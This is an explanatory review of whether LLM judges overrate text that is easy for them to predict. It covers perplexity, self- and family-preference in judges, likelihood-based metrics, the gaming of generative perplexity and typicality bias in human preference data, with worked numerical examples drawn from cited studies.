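# Why language models may score well on generated text that resembles their pretraining data

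## What the claim is and how familiarity is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text, such as answers, summaries and stories, by predicting it one piece at a time. Researchers and companies now also use LLMs to grade text, much of it written by other LLMs. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. LLM judges help to rank chatbots on public leaderboards and to choose the examples used to train new models, because human raters are slow and expensive and many tasks have no single right answer for a computer to check.

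One hypothesis is that language models used as judges score text too highly when it is easy for them to predict, as text written by language models tends to be. If so, machine ratings of machine writing are too high, and anyone who relies on them will overestimate the system being rated. People often describe this loosely as a preference for text that resembles the judge's training data, but that description conflates several separate things.

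### How a model grades a text

Most judging follows one of three formats. In direct rating, the judge reads one text and returns a number. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a news article, a summary of it and a definition of one quality, such as coherence. They asked it to rate the summary on that quality with a whole number from 1 to 10, then give a rationale.

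In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two texts and picks the better one. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) labelled two answers to the same user question as A and B, then scored each answer using the probabilities the judge gave to the two letters. If a judge gives 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, then A's score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Judges often favour one position in the prompt regardless of the text there, so Wataoka and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and averaged the scores.

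More recently, evaluators have turned to rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), an output passes only if the judge answers Yes to every check. Other rubrics give each criterion a weight. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses one of these, HealthBench, which has 48,562 criteria for medical chat assistants. Some criteria are negative, so an answer that meets them loses points.

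Some of the formats leave more room for taste than others. A small preference is enough to decide a pairwise comparison when two answers are nearly equal, but a criterion such as "no commas" should leave almost no room for taste.

### Log-likelihood and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, the program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text so far and repeats.

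The probabilities are learned in two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in billions of tokens of text, mostly from web pages, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. Post-training then changes the probabilities further to turn the model into an assistant, using example answers to instructions, pairs of answers marked with the one raters preferred, and problems with checkable solutions.

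A model can also score a text that somebody else wrote. The experimenter feeds in the text token by token and records how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The sum of the logarithms of those probabilities is the log-likelihood. It falls as a text gets longer, since no probability exceeds 1, so researchers usually divide it by the number of tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of that average with the sign reversed:

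perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N )

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability of one token given the tokens before it. Lower perplexity means the text was easier for the model to predict.

If a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39. The mean is −1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or 2.83. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 2.83 equally likely tokens. If the last token were instead a rare word with probability 0.01, its logarithm would be −4.61, the mean would drop to −1.84, and the perplexity would more than double to 6.32. In a text of 100 tokens, the same swap would raise perplexity by only about 3 percent, because each token counts for less in the average.

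Some papers skip the exponential and report the average surprise per token in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. An increase of 0.69 nats per token doubles the perplexity.

Perplexity depends on the model as much as on the text. Jurafsky and Martin score the string "red red red red blue" with two toy models. One gives each of three colours a probability of 1/3 and has a perplexity of 3, while the other gives red a probability of 0.8 and has a perplexity of 1.89. They add that the perplexities of two models are comparable only if the models have identical vocabularies. The safest comparison therefore uses the same model to score different texts.

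Outsiders often cannot do even this for closed models, because they cannot obtain the probabilities. Wataoka and colleagues left GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo out of their perplexity analysis for that reason. Stureborg and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings of summaries with perplexity computed under text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, so their perplexity figures come from a model related to the judge rather than from the judge itself.

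### The claim as a chain

The hypothesis rests on two premises. The first is that text generated by language models is easy for language models to predict. The second is that language models used as judges overrate text that is easy for them to predict. If both hold, these judges' ratings of generated text are inflated.

When the same model writes and judges the text, the first premise is close to true by construction, since generating text means drawing tokens to which the model assigns high probability. The premise needs evidence when the writer and judge are different models. The second premise is more contested. Stureborg and colleagues named it familiarity bias in 2024, and Wataoka and colleagues proposed it as the reason for self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers.

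The inflation depends on both how much more predictable generated text is and how strongly the judge rewards predictability. Suppose that generated text is 0.4 nats per token more predictable to the judge than human text of the same quality, and that the judge adds half a point on a ten-point scale for each nat per token. The inflation is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2 points. These numbers are invented and the linear relation is a simplification. Because the two factors multiply, even a strong bias does not distort a comparison between equally predictable texts. The bias could raise every chatbot's score on a leaderboard by the same amount, without changing their order, and still favor a chatbot over a human writer.

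### Three properties that are easy to confuse

"Familiar" can mean that a text resembles the judge's pretraining corpus, that it has low perplexity under the judge, or that the judge or a related model wrote it.

These properties often occur together. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (each a developer's series of related models) judge answers from those families. Answers from the judge's own family had a mean log-probability of −0.69 per token under the judge, against −1.38 for answers from other families, which correspond to perplexities of roughly 2 and 4. Some preference for the judge's own family remained after the analysis accounted for likelihood, however, so authorship and predictability did not coincide completely.

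Resemblance to pretraining data, predictability and authorship are separate properties of a text. A page of phone numbers resembles much of what a web crawl contains, but no model can predict the digits. A sentence repeated twenty times is very predictable by the end, though few documents in a well-filtered corpus look like that. Texts written by the same model can also differ in predictability. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), one model wrote short stories at sampling temperatures of 1.0 and 1.3. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often, and the stories written at 1.3 were 0.77 nats per token harder for an outside model to predict, which more than doubles the perplexity.

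Self-preference is a judge's preference for its own outputs, while family preference is its preference for the outputs of related models, such as other sizes in the same series. A single measure can easily mix the two. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked their own family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than judges from other families ranked the same answers. That average includes answers the judges wrote themselves, so it cannot show how much of the preference extends to relatives. Pombal and colleagues avoid this by excluding the judge's own outputs from their family measure. They also point out that most models are probably related to some degree, through similar training data or training on one another's outputs, and that nobody has settled how to measure this.

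The remedy depends on what causes the judge's preference. If the judge prefers text because it wrote it, using a judge from a different developer should remove the preference. If it prefers text with low perplexity, switching judges helps only to the extent that the text has higher perplexity under the new judge. A preference for text that resembles the pretraining corpus would be the hardest to remedy, because models from many developers are trained on much the same web pages, and a panel of judges from different developers could share the bias.

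### Why perplexity is only a proxy for resemblance to pretraining data

Measuring resemblance to a pretraining corpus directly requires access to the corpus, and developers of closed models do not publish theirs. Direct measurement is easier with open corpora. Jurafsky and Martin describe infini-gram, a project that can look up word sequences of any length in a collection of 5 trillion tokens. The studies of judges discussed here instead use perplexity, which reflects much besides the pretraining corpus.

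Post-training is one such influence. Nik Khah and Bahreini studied OLMo-2, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They scored the same stories with the base model, which has had only pretraining, and with the final, post-trained model. On stories written by a model from an intermediate stage, the final model's loss was 0.57 nats per token lower than the base model's, which makes its perplexity about 43 percent lower. The two models share their pretraining, so the difference must come from the later training. Stock assistant phrases probably become familiar in this way. For example, Wataoka and colleagues quote GPT-4 answering a request for a list of blue items with "As a language model AI, I can't see the physical objects around you".

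Perplexity also depends on whether the model is given the prompt. Without it, the first few tokens of a text are hard to predict because the model has no information about the topic. Nik Khah and Bahreini first scored stories on their own, and a story consisting of the single word "Silence" scored 6.2 nats per token, a perplexity of nearly 500. They then put the writing prompt in front, as the writer had seen it, and averaged over the story's tokens only. Published studies differ on whether to include the prompt. Wataoka and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each answer given the user's question, while Stureborg and colleagues describe calculating it on the text of the summary. A summary that copies phrases from its article could have ordinary perplexity when scored alone but extremely low perplexity when scored with the article in front of it.

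Length itself affects perplexity, because a longer text averages a hard-to-predict opening over more tokens. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) reports that average perplexity fell as average text length rose across its datasets. In one of its examples, a short Chinese sentence had a perplexity of 17.21, and adding a long string of nonsense words in front of it lowered the perplexity to 5.85, which is hard to call a gain in familiarity.

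Repetition and punctuation can change perplexity just as much. In *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022), doubling one short text cut its perplexity from 140.1 to 17.0, and deleting the last punctuation mark of another raised it from 952.6 to 1,870.9. These tests used older models and very short texts, where a single token has a large effect, so the changes would be smaller in a full-length answer.

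Simplicity also lowers perplexity. In the text of their own book, Jurafsky and Martin put the relative frequency of "the" at 0.06 and that of "polyphonic" at 0.0000018. A passage of common words in common orders will have low perplexity under almost any model of English, whichever web pages the model learned from.

A correlation between a judge's scores and low perplexity could therefore come from a preference for simple text, assistant-like text or long text. Length is a particular concern because LLM judges tend to favour longer answers. Nik Khah and Bahreini include the difference in length in their statistical model to separate a preference for long stories from a preference for predictable ones.

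### When a preference counts as a bias

Some preference for predictable text is correct. Jurafsky and Martin compare the sentence "all of a sudden I notice three guys standing on the sidewalk" with the same words in a jumbled order. The jumbled version is far less probable, and any competent judge should rate it lower. Human experts show the same tendency on realistic material, even without access to any model's probabilities. When Stureborg and colleagues grouped news summaries by experts' coherence ratings, average perplexity fell steadily from 7.03 for the lowest-rated summaries to 6.36 for the highest-rated. Presumably well-organised prose is both better and easier to predict.

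A bias is a departure from a standard. A judge has a familiarity bias if the gap between its score and the standard's score widens as perplexity falls. A judge that scores every text too high by the same amount therefore has no familiarity bias. Neither does a judge whose scores rise as perplexity falls, if the standard's scores rise at the same rate.

Human ratings are the usual standard for open-ended writing. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) defines overrating as assigning a higher label than human assessors did. In a pairwise comparison, the corresponding errors are calling a tie when humans clearly prefer one text, and choosing the text that humans graded lower.

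Wataoka and colleagues apply the idea to self-preference. Their raw measure is how much more often a judge picks an answer when the answer is its own. For GPT-4 the difference was 0.749, but part of this may be deserved, since GPT-4 wrote good answers. Their main measure of bias therefore compares GPT-4's choices with people's. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other model's. The bias is the difference, 0.52. This figure may still be somewhat too high. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, and the remaining 278 probably contain a larger share of close calls and careless votes, on which a fair judge would also disagree with the human label.

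Human ratings have a deeper weakness as a standard because people may like familiar text too. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite work that found this preference in the human preference data used to train assistants. A judge that matched its human raters perfectly would show no bias by this measure but could still overrate predictable writing.

Using tasks with checkable answers avoids that difficulty. Pombal and colleagues use instructions that a program can verify and look only at the criteria an output fails. They divide the rate at which the judge wrongly marks these criteria as met in its own outputs by the same rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, however lenient the judge is overall. The same calculation would work for familiarity, with low-perplexity outputs in place of the judge's own and high-perplexity outputs in place of the other models'. However,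 the method covers only tasks with checkable answers, and judges are most useful on tasks without them.

Scores can also depart from the standard for reasons other than familiarity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) defines inflation as judged accuracy above true accuracy, and finds it wherever a judge assesses models less accurate than itself. This inflation comes from shared mistakes and doesn't require a preference for predictable wording. The judge compares other models' answers with its own, so when both give the same wrong answer, it marks that answer correct.

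## Theoretical arguments that a scoring model favours text it finds likely

Some automatic metrics favour predictable text by construction, because their score is the text's probability under a model. LLM judges produce scores differently, so this reasoning does not cover them, and the arguments that they also favour predictable text are much weaker.

### Metrics that score a text by its probability

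Prism-src, a metric for machine translation, scores a translation by its average log-probability per token, given the source sentence, under a multilingual translation model. BARTScore and GPTScore apply the same idea to summaries and other text, using the language model BART and models of the GPT type. Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, write the formula that these metrics share roughly as follows:

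score = w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … + w_m log p_m

Each p is the probability of one token, given the tokens before it and some additional text, such as the article being summarised. The weights w are usually equal. If each weight is 1/m, the score is the mean log-likelihood, and sorting texts by score is the same as sorting them by perplexity.

Metrics of this kind are reference-free when they use only the input and the output, without a human-written model answer (a "reference") for comparison. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that every reference-free metric can be used to generate text. A translation system contains a function that scores candidate translations of a source text and a search procedure that looks for the candidate with the highest score. A reference-free metric also scores a candidate using the source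 text, so anyone could add a search procedure to the metric and use it to translate.

It follows that for every source text, some output gets the metric's highest possible score, so no rival system can beat it, however good its translations are. Systems that resemble the metric's underlying model will tend to score well. A translation that is better than the metric's top-scoring output will score lower because it is different. This argument does not apply to metrics that use references, because the translation system never sees the reference.

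One example is the German sentence "Doch er ist nicht krank, er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater", in which "Kater" can mean a tomcat or a hangover. The human reference, with "quite a hangover", scores −1.6 on Prism-src. A translation with "one powerful cat" scores −0.4, which is better. If the logarithms are natural, the reference has a perplexity of about 5.0 and the wrong translation about 1.5. The literal rendering is easy to predict word by word from the German, and the score does not penalise its absurd meaning.

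Deutsch and colleagues found the cat translation by searching for the output that Prism-src scores highest. Across the language pairs they tested, outputs found this way got the best Prism-src scores but only average scores from BLEURT, a metric that compares translations with human references. They had no new human ratings of these outputs, so the evidence that the outputs were mediocre is indirect.

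Human translations scored badly on Prism-src, and for German to English only one competing system scored lower. On two collections of news summaries, nearly all systems beat the human-written summaries on QuestEval, a metric that generates questions from the article and the summary and checks whether each text answers the questions generated from the other. Deutsch and colleagues treat the human text as better, which is likely true on average but may not be true of every summary.

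A third metric, COMET-QE, showed less of this bias. Its developers trained it to predict human ratings of translations, some of them written by people, not to translate. COMET-QE is still reference-free, so some output still gets a score that no system can beat, but that output need not be the most probable one under any model. The argument likewise shows that an LLM judge must score some texts highest, but not that those texts are predictable.

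Deutsch and colleagues also tested whether the metrics give higher scores to translations that resemble the metric's own best output. They measured how similar each system's translations were to that output, and the similarity had an average correlation of 0.95 with Prism-src scores and 0.92 with COMET-QE scores. These correlations are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, since good translations of a sentence resemble one another and any competent metric would score some resemblance highly. Agrawal and colleagues had earlier tested whether Prism-src ranked systems higher than people did when the systems' output was closer to Prism-src's own, and found no such pattern. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists even if it did not distort those rankings.

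### Self-favouring in likelihood-based metrics

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction that metrics built from language models favour text from those same models. They built 20 metrics from versions of BART, T5, FLAN-T5, GPT-2, GPT-3 and Cohere's model, and had the same kinds of models summarise 500 news articles from each of two datasets. The metrics tended to give their highest scores to summaries from their own underlying model. The effect was strongest when the summarising model and the metric's model matched in size and fine-tuning data, and weaker when the metric compared summaries with a human reference.

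Shared training data also mattered. T5 metrics fine-tuned on XSUM, a dataset of one-sentence summaries, scored summaries from BART models fine-tuned on XSUM higher than those from T5 models without fine-tuning. A bias towards related models cannot explain this, but the shortness of XSUM-style summaries might, because the XSUM metrics favoured short texts in general. Most of the other BARTScore and GPTScore versions favoured long texts, which helped the BART models that wrote longer summaries. Length therefore probably explains some of the apparent self-favouring.

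None of the metrics agreed closely with expert ratings (the best correlation was 0.55, for factual consistency). Liu and colleagues had only 100 rated summaries for this test and could not say how much self-favouring contributed to the weak agreement, so the comparison does not show how much it inflates the scores.

### Gaming generative perplexity

Diffusion language models show what happens when researchers use predictability as a measure of quality. These models generate text by refining many positions at once, and the probability they assign to a finished text is usually too hard to compute. Researchers therefore have the model write, then measure the perplexity of its output under another model, typically GPT-2 Large. They call the result generative perplexity. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, split it into two parts:

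generative perplexity = exp( KL + H )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator's distribution of texts is from the scoring model's. H, the generator's entropy, measures how varied its output is. Both are in nats per token. A generator can halve its perplexity by lowering H by 0.69 nats, without getting closer to the scoring model's distribution.

Franca and Tong (2026) prove in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that a generator that always outputs the scoring model's single most probable text gets the best possible score. It scores better than the scoring model's own samples do, because those include less probable texts.

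They then built four generators that involve no training. One repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus in order of frequency, starting with tokens such as "the", a comma and "to". Its generative perplexity was 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real web text and better than that of all but one of the twelve trained models they tested. GPT-2 can presumably predict the list after seeing it once. Researchers often report the variety of words within each text to guard against repetition, but the list had more variety than the text from any trained model.

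Trained models can benefit from the same weakness without producing gibberish. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) compared a diffusion model called MDLM with a faster successor, DiDi-Instruct. DiDi-Instruct's perplexity was better by a factor of 1.5 to 4.7 in all eight comparisons, whether GPT-2 Large or the newer Qwen3-8B-Base did the scoring. A blinded LLM judge rated the quality of MDLM's text higher in seven comparisons and equal in the eighth. DiDi-Instruct often repeated chunks of sensible sentences, and a repeated chunk is easy to predict.

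Adding a second score for each text does not stop a generator from scoring well with very few distinct outputs. Amin and colleagues prove that a generator with only two different outputs can achieve any optimal trade-off between two such scores. For texts of equal length, *Open CDLM* (2026) proves that a generator with at most three outputs can exactly match any other generator's perplexity and average word variety. An LLM judge that grades texts one at a time has the same weakness, because it cannot detect that a system keeps writing the same good text.

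### Text probability and verdict probability

An LLM judge's score is a probability too, or comes from sampling according to one, but it concerns different tokens. These are the two quantities:

text probability = P( text | task )

verdict probability = P( "Yes" | task, text, grading question )

The model calculates the text probability by predicting the text itself, and the verdict probability by predicting a single token after a prompt that contains the text. By definition, a language model doesn't have to assign a higher verdict probability when the text probability is higher. A model might predict every word of a nursery rhyme almost perfectly and still answer "No" when asked whether the rhyme is original. Changing the question from "Is this good?" to "Is this bad?" should reverse the verdict without changing the text probability.

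Franca and Tong had four LLMs judge pairs of texts and turned the wins into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Three of the four judges ranked every untrained generator below every trained model. With Nemotron, the largest judge, the repeating list came last with a rating of 679, against 2,553 for real text. The fourth judge, MiniMax-M3, often called both texts poor and declared a tie. These judges clearly did not always favour text that was predictable under GPT-2 Large. However, rejecting gibberish is easy, and a judge that does so could still mildly prefer the more predictable of two well-formed texts.

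*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares the probability a model gives an answer with the same model's yes-or-no judgement of that answer. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, completed sentences such as "A poodle is a kind of" and separately answered yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The correlation between the log-odds of each answer and the log-odds of "Yes" was 0.76 for naming categories and 0.58 for finding synonyms in context. But both log-odds tend to be high for true answers and low for false ones, which creates a correlation even if likelihood has no influence on the verdict. Among the true answers alone, the correlations fell to 0.55 and 0.33. In some cases the two measures conflicted. "Fruit" was the model's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", yet it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

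Linguists have studied the same gap to learn which measure reveals a model's grasp of grammar. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) cautioned against relying on prompts. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They checked which sentence each model gave the higher probability and which it chose when asked. Both methods were accurate, but they agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

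Longer answers also show a weak link between likelihood and a judge's preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had a judge choose between answers written in different languages, and found a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between the strength of its preference and the difference in log perplexity. That correlation accounts for 9 to 16 percent of the variation in the judge's preferences, and some of that share could reflect differences in quality.

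There is also a theoretical reason to expect no link in an ideal judge. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, consider an agent that is uncertain which answers are correct but never gives an answer it believes to be wrong when someone asks for a right one. They prove that its verdicts satisfy this equation:

odds of "Yes" = r × P( answer | asked for a correct answer ) / P( answer | asked for an incorrect answer )

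The factor r is close to 1 if the agent's preference for common phrases is equally strong whether it is giving right or wrong answers. The frequency of a phrase then cancels out. Suppose the question is what to call a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, and "heart attack" has a probability of 0.5 when the agent is trying to answer correctly and 0.005 when it is trying to answer incorrectly. "Myocardial infarction" is ten times rarer in both cases, at 0.05 and 0.0005. The ratio of the two probabilities is 100 for both phrases, so the agent says "Yes" to either one with a probability of 100/101, or about 99 percent.

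Real models are not such agents, and the theorem covers only answers that are clearly right or wrong. The same paper reports a partial test. On IFEval, a set of instructions with largely checkable requirements, the log-probability of a response correlated at only 0.16 with the log-odds of the model's "Yes". Subtracting the log-probability of the same response without its prompt, which removes much of the effect of common wording, raised the correlation to 0.44. The model's verdicts on IFEval were therefore more closely related to how well a response fitted the request than to how common its wording was. On Python programming tasks, though, the same subtraction lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22.

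### How likelihood could still influence a verdict

A familiarity bias in LLM judges is therefore possible but not guaranteed. One possible mechanism is that a judge uses the same weights to predict text and to evaluate it. After the judge reads a text, its internal state may carry information about how expected each word was, and that information could affect its verdict. Song and colleagues found no sign that models have this kind of special access to their own probabilities. A model's answers to their prompts matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-identical model, such as one that differed only in its random starting weights. A familiarity bias could still exist, since near-identical models assign high probability to the same texts, but the result suggests that a model very similar to the judge would share whatever bias the judge has.

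Shared weights could also make likelihood and score correlate even if likelihood doesn't affect the score. Awuni and colleagues point out that a common cause could make text from a judge's own model family both easier for the judge to predict and more highly rated. For example, a developer might use the same raters' preferences to train a model both to write tidy bulleted answers and to approve of them. In that case, making some other text more predictable would not raise its score.

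A second possible explanation is that models understand rare text less well. A model that has rarely seen a dialect or an experimental style may miss what is good about it. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, ran a related test on 17 open models. Each model had to recognise, for instance, that "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" answers the question "Who did Phil give a book to?" better than "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". He then replaced the capitals and other ordinary kinds of emphasis with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$", which no model would normally write. Accuracy generally fell, but proportionally less when the model chose between the two sentences in a prompt than when he compared their probabilities.

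A judge that understands a text poorly may not give it a lower score, because it can miss flaws as easily as merits. Unusual texts would probably get scores nearer the middle of the scale, which would lower the scores of good texts and raise those of bad ones. A general penalty for unfamiliar text would require a further tendency, such as marking down whatever the judge cannot follow.

The most plausible mechanism may be a learned shortcut. If predictable text is usually better in a judge's training data, the judge could learn to treat predictability as a sign of quality. How reliable that sign is depends on the task. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) sorted models' answers into ten groups by log-probability and compared their accuracy. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, more probable answers were right more often. The correlation was nearly perfect, although averaging within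 groups makes any trend look cleaner than it is. On IFEval, the correlation was negative. One IFEval task is to write an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets, and a short, generic email is more probable than one that complies. A judge that relied on this shortcut would do well on mathematics but overrate bland answers to unusual requests.

The last argument is an analogy with people. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect, and one common explanation is that familiar things take less effort to process. That explanation applies poorly to language models, because a standard model performs the same amount of computation for an expected token as for a surprising one. A judge could still learn people's tastes from the human ratings used in its training.

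### A simple model of the bias

All of these mechanisms predict roughly the same pattern, which a linear equation can express:

score = quality + b × familiarity + noise

Quality is the score the text deserves. Familiarity is its mean log-likelihood per token under the judge, in nats, so higher familiarity means lower perplexity. The coefficient b is the number of points the judge adds for each extra nat, and is zero for an unbiased judge. The equation can hold only for ordinary prose, because most judges put the repeating list of common words at or near the bottom even though it was extremely predictable.

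Suppose a human text has a quality of 4.0, a machine text has a quality of 3.9, and the machine text is 0.5 nats per token more familiar to the judge. If b is 0.3 points per nat, the machine text gains 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15 points, relative to the human text, so it scores 0.05 points higher despite being worse. Any b above 0.2 would reverse the order of these two texts. If the human text had a quality of 4.2 instead, the same bias would shrink its lead but not reverse the order.

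Noise makes the result of a single comparison uncertain. If each score has independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the machine text scores higher about 53 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent under an unbiased judge. Repeating the comparison over thousands of similar pairs would average out the noise but not the bias.

The equation also shows why b is hard to measure. If quality rises by 0.2 points per nat across the texts in a study, an unbiased judge's scores will too, and a researcher who ignores quality will report a bias that does not exist. Adjusting for human ratings helps, but ratings measure quality imperfectly, so part of the false effect usually remains.

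*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that telling a judge a text was its own work or another model's changed the score. Familiarity cannot explain this change, because the text was identical. A test of familiarity should therefore control for authorship by hiding labels and, where possible, comparing texts that are equally likely to seem like the judge's own. Pombal and colleagues test perplexity, self-recognition and length as separate possible explanations of self-preference.

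The texts being compared must also match in length and style. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that LLM judges favour longer answers and are swayed by rich formatting and fake references. Machine-written answers are often longer and more heavily formatted than human ones, and both length and formatting can also change perplexity.

With a fixed judge, researchers can't change a text's perplexity without changing its style at least slightly, because perplexity depends on wording. They can make small edits that should not affect quality, such as swapping a common word for a rarer synonym, but some readers will think the rarer word is worse. Researchers can instead keep the text the same and change the judge, for instance by training it further on similar writing so that the text becomes more predictable. This holds quality, length and style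 fixed, but the extra training may also change how the judge scores writing.

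## Measurements of how predictable machine-written text is

The familiarity hypothesis is true only if machine-written text is easier for a judge to predict than human text of the same quality. In most measurements, machine text is more predictable, but the gap ranges from almost nothing to nearly one nat per token, and some systems write text that is harder to predict than human prose.

### Why generated text tends to be predictable

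Much of the extra predictability of machine-written text comes from how developers adjust a model's probabilities after pretraining. Sampling from the unadjusted probabilities does not by itself make text more predictable than human writing. If a pretrained model had learned the distribution of human text perfectly, its samples would come from that distribution and have the same average perplexity as human text.

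One adjustment to sampling is temperature, T. Before drawing a token, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares these and rescales them to about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. The perplexity of the chosen tokens, measured with the original probabilities, falls from 3.1 to 2.5.

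Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens altogether. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p set to 0.9, it would drop the fourth token in the example above, which lowers the perplexity to 2.8.

### Comparisons under an outside model

*Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) reports that a model's own text often has the lowest perplexity under that model. Human text generally has a higher perplexity, and human text that the model has edited falls in between. To test whether the text is also predictable to other models, researchers usually score it with GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019.

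Rewriting allows a fairly controlled comparison, because the human and machine versions tell the same story. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen took 300 first-person stories, averaging 244 words, from a collection that includes Reddit posts, transcribed oral histories and written recollections. He asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each to improve every story while preserving its meaning. Mean perplexity under GPT-2 was 22.8 for the originals, 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites, 20.7 for Claude's and 21.8 for Gemini's.

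GPT-5.4 changed the style of the stories least but lowered their perplexity most, while Gemini changed the style most and lowered perplexity least. All three models used longer and more varied words than the original writers, which should raise perplexity, yet their rewrites were still more predictable. Gemini increased variety the most, which is a likely reason it lowered perplexity least.

Some of the drop in perplexity comes from ordinary copy-editing. One storyteller wrote about a "reoccurring issue" in a long run-on sentence, and GPT-5.4 changed the phrase to "recurring issue" and broke up the sentence. A human editor would probably have lowered the perplexity too, and many readers would call the result better.

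GPT-2 is also a poor stand-in for a current judge. Van Nuenen used its smallest version, which has 124 million parameters and predates chat assistants. A newer model has probably been trained on a lot of assistant-written text, which could widen the gap. It may also predict informal human writing better, or have been trained on these particular stories, either of which could narrow the gap.

Other comparisons have mostly found the same pattern. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) measured perplexity with five small models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families and found it systematically lower for LLM text, so its detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine authorship. On 200 samples from M4, a dataset for testing such detectors, *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found a mean perplexity of 30.2 for machine text and 40.0 for human text, with wide variation in both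 groups. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a random human text would be more predictable than a random machine text about a third of the time.

*Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), which compared models at making machine text sound human, found a much larger gap for Mistral-7B, whose output had a perplexity of 9.03, against 23.69 for human reference texts. The output of two BART models was an exception and was slightly less predictable than the human texts.

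| Machine text | Source | Human perplexity | Machine perplexity | Gap (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 rewrites | van Nuenen | 22.8 | 17.7 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrites | van Nuenen | 22.8 | 20.7 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrites | van Nuenen | 22.8 | 21.8 | 0.04 |
| M4 samples | *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* | 40.0 | 30.2 | 0.28 |
| Mistral-7B | *Please Make it Sound like Human* | 23.69 | 9.03 | 0.96 |
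| BART-large | *Please Make it Sound like Human* | 23.69 | 27.15 | −0.14 |

The gaps in the table are approximate because they come from average perplexities rather than individual texts. A judge that added half a point for each nat would raise GPT-5.4's rewrites by about 0.13 points relative to the originals, Gemini's by 0.02, and Mistral-7B's text by almost 0.5 relative to the human references.

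### Typicality bias in human preferences

Post-training can make text more predictable still, if the people whose preferences guide it like predictable text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias. They model the reward that a response earns from human raters as follows:

reward = true usefulness + α × log-likelihood + noise

The log-likelihood of the response comes from a pretrained base model, and α measures how much raters favour likely text. The equation has the same form as the one for a biased judge, with human raters in place of the judge.

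To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and tested whether the response with the higher average log-likelihood per token was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An α of 0.57 means an advantage of one nat per token multiplies the odds of being rated more helpful by about 1.8.

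The estimates show that raters favoured more likely text, but some of that preference may have been justified, because equally correct answers can differ in quality.

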